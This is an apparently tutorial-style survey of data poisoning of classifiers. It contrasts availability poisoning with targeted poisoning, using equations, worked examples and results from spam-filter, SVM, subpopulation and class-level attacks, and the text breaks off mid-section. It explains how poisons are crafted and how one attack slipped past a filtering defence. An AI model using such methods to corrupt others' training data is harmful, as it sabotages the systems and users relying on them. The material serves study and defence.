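# Classical and advanced data poisoning: lowering overall accuracy versus misclassifying chosen inputs

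## How training data shapes a classifier, and what it means to poison it

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker adds or alters some of the training examples, someone else unknowingly trains a model on them, and the model makes mistakes that the attacker wanted. Computer security researchers described the first such attacks around 2006. Researchers have since poisoned image classifiers, speech recognisers and recommendation systems.

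Attackers pursue two different goals. *Availability poisoning* makes the model inaccurate on new inputs in general, so that nobody can rely on it. *Targeted poisoning* makes the model misclassify one or a few inputs that the attacker has chosen, while it stays accurate on nearly everything else. Both work even when every step of training runs correctly.

### Training a small image classifier

Much of the research on poisoning uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, including dogs, frogs and ships. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, so to a computer it is a list of 3,072 numbers. Each also has a label naming its class. The collection has 50,000 images for training and another 10,000 for testing.

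A classifier for these images is a function that turns the 3,072 numbers into ten probabilities, one per class. What it computes depends on its parameters, which are adjustable numbers. ResNet-18, a common small neural network, has about 11 million of them. They start out random, and the first predictions are guesswork. Training then changes the parameters so as to reduce the *loss*, a measure of how wrong the predictions are. For a single image the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the labelled class. A probability of 0.99 costs 0.01, and a probability of 0.001 costs 6.9. Training minimises the average over all $n$ training examples:

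$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $x_i$ for an image and $y_i$ for its label. The training program takes a small batch of images, computes which change in the parameters would lower the loss on that batch, takes a small step in that direction, and repeats this many thousands of times.

The formula does not distinguish honest labels from false ones. Each example has the same weight, $1/n$, but some affect the parameters more than others. To a first approximation, an image's effect grows with the gap between 1 and the probability that the network gives to its labelled class. If a photograph of a dog is labelled "dog" and the network gives that class a probability of 0.99, the gap is 0.01. If somebody changes the label to "frog", to which the network gives a probability of 0.001, the gap is 0.999 and the effect is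 about a hundred times as strong. This is one reason why a few bad examples can matter more than their number suggests, at least until the network has adapted to them.

Accuracy is the share of images for which the most probable class is the correct one. *Training accuracy* is measured on the 50,000 images used to set the parameters. *Test accuracy* is measured on the other 10,000, so it reflects generalisation, or how well the classifier does on new images. The two can differ widely because an over-parameterised network, one with enough parameters to fit every training example, can reproduce wrong labels as well as right ones. Test accuracy on unmodified inputs is also called *clean accuracy*. Each CIFAR-10 test image accounts for 0.01 percentage points of clean accuracy. An attacker who causes one more test image to be misclassified and changes no other prediction would lower it from, say,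 94.00% to 93.99%, which is less than the usual difference between two training runs on unpoisoned data with different random starts.

### Decision boundaries and feature space

An image of 3,072 numbers is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The *decision boundary* between two classes is the surface where the classifier assigns both classes the same probability. It separates the images the classifier labels as dogs, for example, from those it labels as frogs. Training determines where the boundary lies. The boundary has a complicated shape in the space of raw pixels because two photographs of the same dog may share almost no pixel values.

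A neural network deals with this in stages, or layers. All the layers before the last one convert the image into a shorter list of numbers, its *features*. In ResNet-18 there are 512. The space of these lists is *feature space*, and the layers that lead to it form the *feature extractor*. If $\phi(x)$ is the feature list of image $x$, the last layer gives each class $k$ the score $w_k \cdot \phi(x) + b_k$, a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. Dog and frog tie where

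$$(w_{dog} - w_{frog}) \cdot \phi(x) + (b_{dog} - b_{frog}) = 0,$$

which is the equation of a flat surface. So however tangled the boundary is among pixels, it is flat in feature space, and two images with nearly the same features almost always receive the same class, whatever they look like to a person.

How much of the network the victim trains matters a good deal for poisoning. A victim with plenty of data may train all 11 million parameters from a random start. One with less data often downloads a network that others have trained on a larger collection, freezes its feature extractor, and trains only a new last layer. This form of *transfer learning* leaves just 5,130 parameters to adjust for ten classes. With a frozen extractor, every image keeps a fixed place in feature space, and training only moves the flat boundaries between those places. An attacker who has the same extractor can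 compute the places in advance. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, regard this as realistic because most transfer learning starts from the same few public models. When the victim trains the whole network, the places shift during training, including those of the attacker's examples, so the attacker has to anticipate where they will end up.

### What an attacker can reach and change

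Computer security ordinarily tries to keep outsiders away from a system, but Goldblum and colleagues point out that the people who assemble training sets often invite them in. They collect images and text from anonymous web pages, so an attacker can put altered files online and wait for a collecting program to pick them up. Services that learn from their users, such as chatbots and spam filters, take the attacker's contribution directly. Much of this happens because gathering and labelling data is slow and expensive. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) note in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, that many organisations have to rely on outside sources they cannot vouch for.

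Cinà and colleagues also list cases from outside the laboratory. In 2016, Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from its conversations, picked up offensive statements from users. A group of extremists submitted pictures of wheeled portable ovens to Google's image search under the label "Jewish baby strollers". These crude efforts needed no mathematics. They are evidence that outsiders can get harmful data into real systems, but much weaker evidence that anyone outside research uses the refined methods.

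A *poison* is a training example that the attacker has added or altered. Attackers can rarely edit someone else's training set, but they can often contribute new material to it, so *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, which studies an older type of classifier, lets the attacker add examples. Other studies let the attacker replace or modify existing ones. The *poisoning budget* is the share of examples that the attacker may add or alter, measured against either the clean set or the whole set. Adding 500 poisons to 50,000 clean images gives 1% of the clean set and 0.99% of the whole, a negligible difference, but adding 25,000 gives 50% and 33%.

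Attackers also differ in how much control they have over labels. In a *label-flip* attack, the attacker changes only the images' labels. This fails if the victim's own staff assign or check the labels. The attacker can then use *clean-label* poisons, which do their damage through small changes to the images and carry labels that look correct to a person.

Finally, attacks differ in how much the attacker knows. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks (2022)* distinguishes three cases: an attacker who has the training data, test data, model and training procedure; one who has all of these except the test data; and one who has only the training data. Attackers who do not know the victim's model usually train a substitute, called a *surrogate*, design the poisons against it, and hope that they also work on the real one. Results obtained with full knowledge therefore describe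 a worst case. In targeted poisoning, the attacker normally also has to know the chosen input beforehand. Cinà and colleagues warn against expecting poisons built for one test image to work on another, even one from the same class.

### One spam filter, attacked in both ways

Availability poisoning shifts the decision boundary over a wide region, so that many inputs end up on the wrong side. Targeted poisoning only needs to shift the boundary near one input, the *target*, far enough to put that input in the class the attacker wants, the *base class*. An early study of email carried out both attacks on the same system.

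Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a free program with over 700,000 downloads at the time. SpamBayes learns from emails marked as spam or as *ham*, meaning legitimate mail, and sorts new messages into spam, ham and "unsure". It is not a neural network. For every word $w$ it computes a score that comes down to a comparison of two shares:

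$$\text{score}(w) = \frac{s(w)}{s(w) + h(w)}$$

Here $s(w)$ is the share of spam emails in the training set that contain the word, and $h(w)$ is the corresponding share of ham emails. A score near 1 suggests spam. After some smoothing, the program combines the scores of the most informative words into a score for the message.

The attacker in this study could only send email. Nelson and colleagues assumed that the victim would later train the filter on those messages and label them as spam. The labels were correct, since the messages really were spam, so the attacker poisoned the training data only through the choice of words.

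The general attack, called the *dictionary attack*, fills each message with tens of thousands of words that also occur in legitimate mail. In an invented example, the training set has 5,000 ham and 5,000 spam emails, and the word "tender" occurs in 50 of the ham and 5 of the spam. Its score is 0.09, a strong sign of ham. Adding 101 attack emails that contain the word and are labeled as spam raises the score to 0.68. These emails make up only about 1% of the enlarged training set, but they increase the number of emails containing "tender" from 55 to 156.

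In the experiment, 101 attack emails made up 1% of the training set. When they contained the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet, a network of online discussion groups, they caused the filter to misclassify 36% of legitimate mail, and Nelson and colleagues judged the filter useless from that point on. They acknowledged that the attack added far more text than its share of messages suggests. At 2% of the messages, the Usenet version contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail together.

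Their *focused attack* aimed to block a single future email. They gave the example of a contractor who tries to stop a customer from receiving a rival's bid by sending the customer spam full of the rival's company name, products and employees. They tested the attack on 20 randomly chosen legitimate emails, using a clean training set of 5,000 messages. When the attacker guessed only 30% of the words in the target and sent 300 attack emails, the filter no longer classified 60% of the targets as legitimate. (The paper prints 300 as 16% of the clean set, but it is 6%.) With half the words guessed and 100 attack emails, 2% of the clean set, the figure was 32%. The attack clearly had an effect, but the exact percentages deserve little weight because there were only 20 targets.

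Nelson and colleagues derived both attacks by asking which attack email would most raise the expected spam score of the next legitimate message. An attacker who knows nothing about that message should include every possible word (the dictionary attack), while one who knows the message needs only the words in it (the focused attack). Both attacks corrupt the same learning algorithm in the same way, but they differ in how much the attacker knows about the message to be misclassified.

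Nelson and colleagues tested a defence that trained small filters with and without a suspect email and compared the results on 50 other messages. Including a dictionary email reduced the number of correctly recognised ham messages by at least 6.8 on average, while including ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4, so a simple threshold caught every dictionary email with no false alarms. The method failed against the focused attack because that attack targeted a message that had not yet arrived. This is consistent with the idea that a focused attack leaves other mail alone, but the evidence is indirect, because they measured the attack on its targets and did not report the filter's accuracy on the rest of the mail.

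### "Classical" and "advanced"

Availability poisoning is also called "classical" poisoning, and targeted poisoning is also called "advanced". Both names come from *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2020), a survey mainly about backdoors, which are planted behaviours that appear only when an input contains a trigger pattern. The survey's first version described data poisoning simply as an attempt to degrade predictions on ordinary inputs. The 2022 version divides it into the classical and advanced kinds. *Towards Sample-specific Backdoor Attack with Clean Labels via Attribute Trigger* (2023) adopted both names, using a 2015 paper as its example of classical poisoning and a 2021 paper as its example of advanced poisoning.

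The history does not show one kind growing out of the other, despite what those dates suggest. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, by Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, distinguished targeted from indiscriminate attacks in 2006, and the spam study carried out both two years later. Nevertheless, a survey by Cinà and colleagues dates the start of targeted poisoning to 2017, and one by Goldblum and colleagues credits a paper from that year with being the first to study it. The later date may be right for attacks in which the attacker computes the poisons by optimisation against a trained model, but it cannot be right for targeted poisoning in general, because the focused attack of 2008 tampered only with training data and aimed at one chosen, unmodified email.

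More recent work mostly uses descriptive names, such as "targeted" and "untargeted" in *Securing AI Systems (2025)*. The meaning of "availability" has also changed. Nelson and colleagues called any attack that made the filter block legitimate mail an availability attack, including the focused attack. Cinà and colleagues use the term only for attacks that degrade a model for its legitimate users in general, and they classify targeted poisoning as an integrity violation.

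## Lowering accuracy and flipping one prediction: the two goals defined

In both attacks, the victim collects examples and trains a model on them. The attacks differ in what the attacker wants from the trained model. Mathematicians write such situations as *two-level* (or bilevel) optimisation problems, in which one party chooses first, knowing that another will then optimise its own objective.

### One training problem, two objectives

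Let $D$ be the clean training examples, $P$ the poisons, and $\ell(\theta; x, y) = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$ the loss on one example. The victim's part is the *inner problem*:

$$\theta^*(P) \in \arg\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)\, \in\, D \cup P} \ell(\theta; x, y)$$

This is ordinary training on everything in the set. The notation $\theta^*(P)$ records that the finished parameters depend on the poisons. The attacker chooses $P$ by solving an *outer problem*. For availability poisoning it is

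$$\max_{P}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\ell(\theta^*(P); x, y)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over fresh, ordinary inputs with their correct labels. The attacker cannot see future inputs, so in practice a held-back sample of clean examples takes their place.

For targeted poisoning, the attacker picks a target $x_t$ and a base class $y_b$ and solves

$$\min_{P}\; \ell(\theta^*(P); x_t, y_b).$$

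Lowering the loss under a false label means raising the probability of that label. Suppose the target is a photograph of a frog and the clean model gives "dog" a probability of 0.001, so the loss under the label "dog" is 6.9. If the attacker brings that loss below 0.69, the probability of "dog" rises above one half, and the model will certainly classify the photograph as a dog.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, use this form. They describe the attacker's goal as changing one prediction and leaving all others intact, but their formula has no term for the other predictions. With a small budget it may not need one, because the victim's own training on the clean examples does much of the preserving. Cinà and colleagues give a version that includes the requirement:

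$$\min_{P}\; \ell(\theta^*(P); x_t, y_b) + \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\ell(\theta^*(P); x, y)\big]$$

The added term is the quantity that an availability attacker maximises. The availability attacker therefore wants to lower general accuracy, while the targeted attacker, like the victim, wants to keep it high.

Cinà and colleagues define the first term over a set of target examples instead of a single input. Some attacks target one exact file, but an attacker who wants a camera to misread a particular road sign cannot know the light or angle in advance, so the poisons have to work on views the attacker did not have when making them.

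In all these problems, $P$ is limited by a poisoning budget, and often by a cap on how much each image may change. Without these limits the problems would be trivial, because an attacker could replace the whole training set with randomly labeled examples.

### Why the outer problem is hard

The poisons affect the attacker's objective only through $\theta^*(P)$, the outcome of training. To find out whether a slightly different poison would be better, the attacker would in principle have to retrain the model. If one training run took ten minutes, testing 1,000 small adjustments one after another would take about a week.

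Calculus offers a shortcut. At the end of training the loss $L$ is flat, meaning that its gradient with respect to the parameters is zero. If the attacker changes a poison $x_p$ slightly, the parameters must move by just enough to make the gradient zero again. That condition gives

$$\frac{d\theta^*}{dx_p} = -H^{-1}\, \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial \theta\, \partial x_p},$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The attacker multiplies this by the gradient of the outer objective and learns in which direction to change the poison. The early attacks on support vector machines worked this way. For ResNet-18's 11 million parameters, $H$ would have some 120 trillion entries. The formula also assumes that training has come to rest at a well-defined minimum, which is doubtful for a deep network. Practical attacks on deep networks therefore solve easier substitute problems,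 for example by assuming that the feature extractor stays fixed.

Random initialization also makes poisoning harder. A neural network has many parameter settings with nearly the same training loss, and the initialization partly determines which one the victim's training reaches. Poisons that work against one setting may fail against another.

Availability poisoning has an extra obstacle, because the victim minimises the loss on clean examples while the attacker tries to maximise it on other, similar clean examples. If much of the training set is clean, each step the victim takes to fit that clean data tends to undo the attack. Yu and Sakuma (2025), in *Beyond Full Poisoning*, hypothesise that this conflict is why many availability attacks fail once some of the data is clean. They avoid the conflict by changing the objective, so that the attacker first trains a deliberately bad model and then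 looks for poisons that bring the victim's parameters close to that model's. A targeted attacker has much less of this trouble because the target is not in the training set. No training example directly trains the victim to predict the target's correct label, although similar images do so indirectly.

### How researchers score each attack

Researchers score availability poisoning by comparing the model's clean accuracy after the attack with that of a model trained without poisons. Attackers optimise the loss instead, because accuracy changes only when a prediction flips and so can't guide small improvements. A higher loss doesn't always mean lower accuracy. With two classes, lowering the probability of the correct class from 0.51 to 0.49 makes a correct prediction wrong but raises the loss by only 0.04. Lowering it from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises the loss by 4.6 but changes no prediction, because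 the answer was already wrong.

Researchers evaluate targeted poisoning by its attack success rate and the model's clean accuracy. A single attempt either succeeds or fails, so measuring a success rate requires many attempts, with different targets and repeated training runs. Researchers must also decide what counts as success. Xu and colleagues require the model to assign the base class, which is stricter than accepting any wrong answer. In one comparison, they removed 1,135 of 9,000 pairs of target and base class because the clean model already gave the wrong answer the attacker wanted, so no attack was needed.

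An attacker's chance of success depends heavily on the target image and on the class the attacker wants, so an average over targets does not give the chance for any particular image. Xu and colleagues attacked the first 100 test images of planes in CIFAR-10, trying each of the nine other classes as the base class, with poisons making up 1% of the whole training set. They trained eight models for each of the 900 combinations. The average success rate was 78.94%, but the attack succeeded all eight times for 58.67% of the combinations and at most three times for 17.44%.

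The same term means something different in backdoor research, where Li and colleagues define the attack success rate as the share of inputs with the trigger that one poisoned model assigns to the attacker's class. The figures are not comparable, because a backdoor rate of 90% means that a single model assigns nine out of ten triggered inputs to that class, while the same rate in targeted poisoning means that nine out of ten attacks each changed the classification of one input.

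### Two older distinctions

The names "availability" and "targeted" come from two different scales. Barreno and colleagues set these out in 2006 and kept them in a longer treatment in 2010. They were thinking of systems that separate hostile inputs from harmless ones, such as spam filters and intrusion detectors. An *integrity* attack gets something hostile accepted as harmless. An *availability* attack causes so many errors, typically by blocking harmless inputs, that legitimate users lose the service. Separately, an attack can be *targeted*, aimed at a particular input or a small set, or *indiscriminate*, aimed at a broad class of inputs. For a spam filter this gives four combinations:

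| | Targeted | Indiscriminate |
|---|---|---|
| **Integrity** | Get one particular scam email into the inbox | Get spam in general into the inbox |
| **Availability** | Block one rival's bid (the focused attack) | Block legitimate mail in general (the dictionary attack) |

The scheme does not fit image classifiers well. If the classes are dogs and frogs, for example, neither is hostile, so there is no natural difference between letting an input through and blocking it. Cinà and colleagues instead define an integrity violation as a malicious result that the attacker gets without disturbing normal operation. They still treat the number of affected inputs as a separate question, and they also add the question of whether the attacker wants a specific wrong class or any wrong class. But when they sort actual poisoning attacks, they always pair availability with indiscriminate and integrity with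 targeted.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) current taxonomy does the same. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) define an availability breakdown as interference with other users' timely and reliable access to a system, and an integrity violation as forcing the system to produce predictions that suit the attacker. Neither definition mentions how many inputs are affected. In their chapter on poisoning, though, availability attacks degrade a model indiscriminately on all inputs, while targeted and backdoor attacks violate integrity on a small set. The taxonomy therefore covers only two of the four combinations of goal (availability or integrity) and scope (all inputs or a small set).

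Some industrial plants use a trained detector to detect attacks on their control systems, and retrain it on data collected during operation. An attacker who imitates faulty sensor signals while this data is being collected can train the detector to miss real attacks later. Vassilev and colleagues give this as an example of availability poisoning, but under the older scheme it is an integrity attack, because hostile signals pass as harmless and the plant's operators notice nothing wrong.

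Availability also covers more than accuracy. Cinà and colleagues mention "sponge" poisoning, which makes a model slower to answer. A model that is too slow is unavailable to its users even if it is accurate, but the outer objective above does not describe this case. Yu and Sakuma use "availability attack" more narrowly, for imperceptible changes to existing training images, and call attacks that add examples or visibly alter them "indiscriminate". Both kinds of attack lower overall accuracy, so both are availability poisoning under the equations above.

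The two kinds of poisoning attack on classifiers differ mainly in how many inputs they affect, and the words "integrity" and "availability" add little to that distinction. The words matter more when an error in one direction is much more harmful than an error in the other, as with a spam filter.

### Is a poisoned model good on training data and bad on test data?

Li and colleagues define classical poisoning as reducing generalisation, so that the model does well on training samples and badly on test samples. This definition fits attacks that perturb the whole training set, if "training samples" means the altered images. It does not fit every attack that lowers accuracy, as a small invented example shows.

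A classifier sorts animals by a single measurement, using one threshold: it labels everything below the threshold a dog and everything above it a frog. The clean training set has 40 dogs spread evenly between 0 and 4 and 40 frogs spread evenly between 6 and 10, so a threshold of 5 makes no mistakes. The attacker then adds 20 poisons at 7.9, all labelled "dog", which is 25% of the clean set and 20% of the whole. If training minimises the number of errors, it moves the threshold to just above 7.9. This misclassifies the 19 frogs below the new threshold, whereas keeping the threshold at 5 would misclassify all 20 poisons.

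The resulting model is right on 81% of the poisoned training set, on 76% of the clean training examples and on about 76% of fresh animals. The poisoning has badly damaged it, but it does little better on its training data than on new data. A more flexible classifier could label a small region around 7.9 as "dog" and reach 100% on the training set, but would misclassify a few fresh frogs nearby. Li and colleagues' definition therefore implicitly requires a model that can fit whatever data it receives. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes probably doesn't meet the definition either, because legitimate emails in the training set contain the words whose scores the attacker has raised.

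Defining availability poisoning by accuracy on new inputs alone avoids this problem.

Their definition of advanced poisoning needs a smaller correction. It describes a model that does well on test samples and badly on chosen samples outside the training set. But the chosen samples are also test samples, in the sense that the model has never seen them, so "well on test samples" can only mean well on average.

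### Backdoors and adversarial examples

A backdoor attack, like targeted poisoning, keeps overall accuracy high, but after training the attacker must add a trigger, such as a small patch, to every input they want misclassified. In the equations, an average over many inputs that all carry the trigger replaces the target $x_t$. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control of both training data and test inputs.

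A trigger can work on any input the attacker can attach it to, including inputs nobody thought of at training time. For this reason, Li and colleagues consider targeted poisoning the more limited threat. However, targeted poisoning works on inputs the attacker cannot modify, such as a rival's email or a photograph taken with someone else's camera.

Some surveys treat targeted poisoning and backdoor attacks as one category. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, contrast "untargeted data poisoning" with "targeted backdoor poisoning", and describe the latter entirely in terms of triggers. Neither category includes an attack on a single unmodified image, although their general formula, which measures the attacker's success on a fixed set of target examples, would cover it.

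Adversarial examples are easier to tell apart. These are inputs with small changes, often invisible to people, that cause an already trained model to err. The attacker solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; \ell(\theta; x_t + \delta, y_b),$$

where $\delta$ is the change to the input. Here the parameters stay fixed and the input moves. In targeted poisoning the input stays fixed and the parameters move. There is no inner training problem, which makes adversarial examples much cheaper to compute. Confusingly, researchers on adversarial examples often call an attack "targeted" when the attacker wants a specific wrong class, whichever input it is applied to.

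### Attacks on a group or a whole class

Many attackers would want more than one error but less than general failure. A malware writer, for example, may want a filter to accept every variant of a program, including variants not yet written. *Poisoning Attacks and Subpopulation Susceptibility*, an interactive article, covers these *subpopulation attacks*, in which the attacker wants errors on one part of the data and as few as possible elsewhere.

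Its main realistic test uses the Adult dataset, drawn from the US census, where a model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The experimenters formed 4,338 groups by combining attributes such as education and occupation, using only people who earned less than that. They then added poisoned examples one at a time until a linear classifier put at least half of the group in the higher bracket. The clean model already did this for 1,602 groups, leaving 2,736 that required poisoning. The attack took 1,490 poisoned examples for people who had never married and 281 for divorced craft and repair workers, although the clean model had classified both groups perfectly.

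These figures depend on the threshold of one half. In earlier trials, the experimenters required errors on the whole group and found that a few unusual members often determined how much poisoned data the attack needed. An attacker who needs every member misclassified would need more poisoned data.

Vassilev and colleagues classify subpopulation attacks as targeted poisoning. Li and colleagues' description of advanced poisoning, which can affect only a few specific samples, does not cover these attacks. In a subpopulation attack, the attacker specifies a rule for who belongs to the group, and the errors extend to people the attacker has never heard of.

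Zhao and Lao (2020), in *Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks*, targeted a still larger group, a whole class. They tried to make a network misclassify CIFAR-10 trucks while preserving its accuracy on the other nine classes. They started from a trained network and continued training it on a small set of images, half of which were poisons. The attacker also controlled the labels. Some poisons were trucks labelled "airplane", altered so that the network would see them as more like trucks and less like airplanes. The aim was to broaden the range of images the network would classify as airplanes as much as possible. Other poisons came from the remaining classes, with correct labels and the features of their own class strengthened, to preserve accuracy on those classes.

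Accuracy on trucks fell by 51.14 percentage points, while no other class lost more than 5.27. Relabelling the trucks in the poisoned half, without altering the images, lowered truck accuracy by only 8.01 points. Relabelling all the poisoned images lowered it by 18.42 points but hurt some other classes more, with deer falling by 32.65. Much of the difficulty was therefore in sparing the other classes. The budget was also very high, and the network continued from earlier training on a small set, so the result gives little idea of what an attacker could do with 1% of a large one.

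Zhao and Lao call this an availability attack. Their other attack fits the term more clearly because it pushes inputs of every kind into one class. In an extreme test, they took a network already trained on ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, and trained it further on only one poisoned image. Accuracy dropped from 74.87% to 6.73%, and the share of images from other classes that the network assigned to the chosen class rose by 85.60 percentage points. Having a "target class" does not make this targeted poisoning, because the attacker chooses the wrong label but not which inputs receive it.

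### From one input to all of them

These cases lie along a line. Suppose that the inputs the attacker wants to spoil make up a share $q$ of all ordinary inputs. If the attack lowers accuracy on them by $a$, and lowers it on the rest by $c$, then clean accuracy falls by

$$q\,a + (1-q)\,c.$$

Targeted poisoning keeps both $q$ and $c$ near zero, while availability poisoning sets $q$ to 1. In the truck experiment, $q$ is about 0.1, and the other nine classes lost 0.46 points on average, although airplanes gained 7.07. Overall accuracy therefore fell by about 5.5 points, of which trucks account for 5.1. An attack that misclassified every truck and did not affect the other classes would lower overall accuracy by at most about ten points.

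| Attack | Inputs the attacker wants misclassified | Change to those inputs after training |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted poisoning | One or a few | None |
| Subpopulation attack | Everyone who fits a description | None |
| Attack on one class | A whole class | None |
| Availability poisoning | Inputs in general | None |
| Backdoor | Any input carrying the trigger | Trigger added |
| Adversarial example | Any input the attacker can alter | Small computed change; training untouched |

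The first four rows form the continuum. Backdoors and adversarial examples fall outside it because they cause errors on inputs that the attacker has modified and can leave predictions on all unmodified inputs unchanged.

No natural cutoff separates targeted poisoning from availability poisoning. Researchers have classified subpopulation attacks as targeted and an attack on one class as an availability attack, even though a subpopulation can be larger than a class. The two terms are clear only for attacks close to one of the extremes, changing a single prediction or lowering accuracy on all inputs, and most experiments study such attacks.

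In the two-dimensional artificial datasets of *Poisoning Attacks and Subpopulation Susceptibility*, the size of a group had no clear relation to the number of poisons needed to attack it. Position mattered more. Groups at the edge of a cluster of points were easy to attack, while one in the middle needed over 800 poisons. The classifier could only draw a straight boundary, so it could not misclassify the middle of a cluster without also misclassifying many of the surrounding points, and the clean examples among those points counteracted the poisons. An attacker who wants a small, isolated error in such a simple model may therefore have to cause a large one.

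## Lowering accuracy by adding a small share of bad examples

Simple models make it easiest to see how a few bad examples can cause errors across all kinds of inputs. The simplest model learns only the average of each class.

### A boundary between two averages

Suppose a classifier sorts inputs into two classes by a single number, with its boundary midway between the class means in its training set. The training set holds 100 examples of each class. The first class has mean 0, the second has mean 10, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The boundary lies at 5, and fewer than one input in a million falls on the wrong side.

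An attacker now adds three poisons at 300, labelled as the first class. They amount to 1.5% of the clean set. The mean of the first class and the boundary become

$$\frac{100 \times 0 + 3 \times 300}{103} \approx 8.7, \qquad \frac{8.7 + 10}{2} \approx 9.4,$$

and the classifier mislabels about a quarter of the second class. A fourth poison does much more harm. It lifts the first mean to 11.5, past the second, so the classes change sides: the classifier assigns everything below 10.8 to the second class, including practically every member of the first. Overall accuracy falls from 87% with three poisons to 39% with four.

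Suppose instead that the victim discards every value above 13. Three poisons at 13 move the first mean to 0.4 and the boundary to 5.2, and the error rate stays below one in a million. The attacker would need about 205 poisons at that value, twice the number of clean examples in the class, to push the boundary to 9.4.

Each example shifts an average in proportion to its distance from it, so one distant poisoned example can outweigh a hundred ordinary ones. Other learning algorithms limit this influence, and an attacker's chance of success depends largely on how they do so.

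### Attacks on linear classifiers

A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with the boundary that has the widest margin. A linear SVM gives each input a score $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, and training reduces the *hinge loss* $\max(0,\, 1 - y f(x))$, where the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, while keeping the weights $w$ small. An example on the correct side of the boundary and beyond the margin has zero loss, and removing it would not change the trained model. A poisoned example therefore has an effect only if it lies on the margin, inside it or on the wrong side of the boundary.

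The attack in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* starts with a copy of an example from one class, labeled as the other class. The attacker then uses the calculus shortcut from the previous section to move this copy in small steps that raise the hinge loss on 500 held-out examples. The attacker updates the SVM after each step and stops when the loss no longer rises. The steps must be small because the formula holds only while no example enters or leaves the margin.

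The researchers attacked linear SVMs trained to distinguish two handwritten digits from MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small greyscale images. Each clean training set had 100 images. In the runs they showed, adding a single poisoned example, equal to 1% of the clean set, raised the test error from 2–5% to 15–20%. A linear SVM's loss can grow without limit as the poisoned example moves away from the data, so they had to cap how far it could move.

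Those figures, which varied a lot between runs, are dramatic partly because the training sets were small. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* includes a test of the same attack on the digits 1 and 7 with training sets of different sizes. The attack grew weaker as the training set grew, even though the number of poisons always equaled 3% of the clean set.

Attackers can lower accuracy more by choosing poisons carefully than by adding errors at random. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, gave random wrong labels to some of 8,000 MNIST training images. Logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities, lost 2.4 percentage points of accuracy when 5% of the labels were wrong and 7 points when 20% were. A random forest, which takes a vote among 100 decision trees, lost less than one point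 in either case. Randomly flipped labels pull the model in different directions, so much of their effect probably cancels out.

### Which data resist

The damage also depends on the data. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) worked out the best attack for a case close to the example of the two averages. The classes follow bell curves with equal spread, the classifier minimises the hinge loss, its single weight can only be $+1$ or $-1$, and the poisoned examples must lie between $-u$ and $u$. The best attack places every poisoned example at either $-u$ or $u$, with the wrong label. This either shifts the boundary or, if $u$ is large enough, flips the sign of the weight.

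For classes centred at $-5$ and $5$ with a spread of 1, and poisons worth 3% of the clean set, their formula gives an error rate of only 0.27% if the attack just shifts the boundary. Placing the poisons farther away does not increase this error, because under the hinge loss a misplaced example pulls on the boundary's position equally hard from any distance. Distant poisons can, however, reverse the classifier. A poison at 199 gives the correct classifier a loss of 200, and 3% of 200 is 6, which is also the average loss of a reversed classifier on the clean examples. Beyond 199, the reversed classifier has the lower total loss, and it gets almost every clean input wrong.

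Suya and colleagues then attacked linear SVMs on real data with four known methods, again adding poisoned points equal to 3% of the clean set, and recorded the most damaging result for each dataset. They measured the distance between the class means along the direction the clean classifier uses to separate them, then divided it separately by the spread of the classes and by the range allowed for poisoned points.

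| Task | Clean error (%) | Added error (points) | Separation / spread | Separation / permitted range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 or 7 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST, 6 or 9 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult (income) | 21.5 | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST, 4 or 9 | 4.3 | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish (dog or fish) | 0.8 | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron (spam or not) | 2.9 | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
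| Enron without borderline emails | 0.2 | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

Accuracy on clean data predicts vulnerability poorly. The Adult classifier is wrong about a fifth of the time, yet poisoning barely lowers its accuracy, while the classifier for the filtered Enron emails is almost perfect on clean data and loses a third of its accuracy. The two ratios predict vulnerability much better, although seven datasets can show only a correlation. To try to separate the ratios' effects, Suya and colleagues filtered out extreme points before training on Enron, which raised the second ratio from 0.01 to 0.11 and left the first unchanged. The attack still raised the error by 25.6 percentage points. So limiting the poisons' range helps, but a linear classifier remains easy to poison if its classes lie close together relative to their spread.

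### The same attacks on neural networks

The SVM attack relies on an exact solution to the training problem, which a neural network does not offer. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, found a way around this. They treated training as a fixed sequence of steps,

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, \nabla L(\theta_t),$$

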